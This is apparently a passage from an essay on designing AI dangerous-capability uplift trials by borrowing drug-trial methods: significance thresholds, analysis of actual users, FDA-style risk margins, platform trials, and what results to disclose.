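| Analysing everyone in their assigned group | Leaving out patients whom the drug didn't help | Dilutes uplift with people who barely used the model | Also estimate the effect on people who used it |
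| A fixed dose | Switching to whichever dose looked best | Locks in weak elicitation | Fix a minimum and allow more |

The 2026 guidelines for AI trials recommend a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, instead of the usual 0.05, because false positives could set bad precedents in a young field. This stricter threshold is sensible when a company claims that its chatbot makes people better at their jobs.

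Using the stricter threshold for a dangerous capability could do real damage. Suppose again that a model doubles success from 10% to 20%. A study with 25 people per group would detect this about 17% of the time at the usual threshold and only about 4% at the stricter one. Reaching 80% power would take roughly 335 people per group at the stricter threshold, compared with 199 at the usual one. Under the guidelines, researchers should plan their sample size for the stricter threshold and consider a different kind of test, equivalence testing, when they want to show that an effect is small or absent. A developer that adopted the threshold but ignored the rest could cite the guidelines to dismiss almost any warning.

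Drug trial guidelines treat the comparison of whole assigned groups as the main result and the effect on people who actually took the drug as a check. In a test for danger, the effect on actual users should count at least as much as the whole-group comparison. Suppose a model raises success from 10% to 30% for people who use it, but half of the AI group hardly touch it. Comparing the whole groups gives a rise of 10 points instead of 20. For a drug, the smaller figure is often more realistic because ordinary patients skip pills too. But a determined attacker will use the model, so the larger figure is closer to the danger.

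### Making the developer exclude a stated harm

Drug regulation offers a better model for such tests. In 2008, after evidence that the diabetes drug rosiglitazone might cause heart attacks, the FDA set limits on cardiovascular risk for new type 2 diabetes drugs. Before approval, a company had to show that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio of serious events, such as heart attacks and strokes, was below 1.8. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3.

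Under this rule, a small trial counts against the company. If a drug doesn't change the risk, the trials need about 122 events in total for a 90% chance of ruling out a risk ratio of 1.8, and about 611 to rule out 1.3. Companies responded by running trials with thousands of patients. These unexpectedly found a rise in heart failure with one drug and protection for the heart with several others. The trials were also expensive. After they found no general increase in heart attacks and strokes, the FDA proposed in 2020 to replace the fixed limits.

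The same calculation gives a rough size for an AI trial. If about 6% of participants finish the task, as in the Active Site trial, and the model has no effect, the trial would need about 1,900 people to rule out a ratio of 1.8. If 25% finish, it would need about 370, or roughly $4.4 million at Active Site's cost per participant. A developer would then have an incentive to choose a task that people can complete, the reverse of its present incentive. The regulator would still have to check that the task was relevant and that a rise from 25% to 45%, a ratio of 1.8, was tolerable.

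The two stages also suit AI. A developer could rule out a very large uplift before release and a smaller one within the following months, as long as it could still restrict the model. For open-weight models, it would have to rule out the smaller uplift before release too.

The EU Code has a partial version of such a rule. Developers must include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, and the margin must allow for under-elicitation and for improvements after the test. But each developer sets its own margin, whereas the FDA set one limit for every company. A common margin would be hard to agree on because nobody knows how a given rise on a proxy task would affect real attacks. Even an imperfect one would stop companies from choosing a margin to suit their own model.

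### What stands in the way

The FDA could impose its limits because no company could sell a new diabetes drug without approval. Most AI models can be released without any authority's approval. Under the EU Code, the developer gives its report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, and can sometimes send the full version up to 15 business days later. Regulators can respond to a poor test only after people have started using the model, when restricting it is more disruptive.

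Trials also take longer than developers wait between releases. Medicine partly solves this problem with platform trials, which keep one plan, one set of sites and a continuing control group while researchers add new treatments and drop old ones. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested many Covid treatments this way. An AI version could add each major model as it appeared, without a new plan or laboratory every time. Results would still come too late for some releases, and researchers would have to compare each model with controls from the same period, since everyone's access to AI keeps changing.

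Openness carries a risk that drug trials rarely face. An attacker might learn from a detailed report of a biological weapons test which steps are hardest and where a model helps most. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers withhold these details from the public, give them to an independent body such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body. A developer could likewise register its plan by depositing a sealed copy with the body before testing starts. This works only if the body has enough expertise and time to read what it receives.

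However, developers can publish most design choices without that risk. An attacker learns very little from the number of participants, the token budget, the model version, the tools the control group had or the score that would have counted as dangerous. Safety is rarely a good reason to hide how large a biology test was or how hard the developer tried to get the model to perform well, even though it is a good reason to hide the questions.
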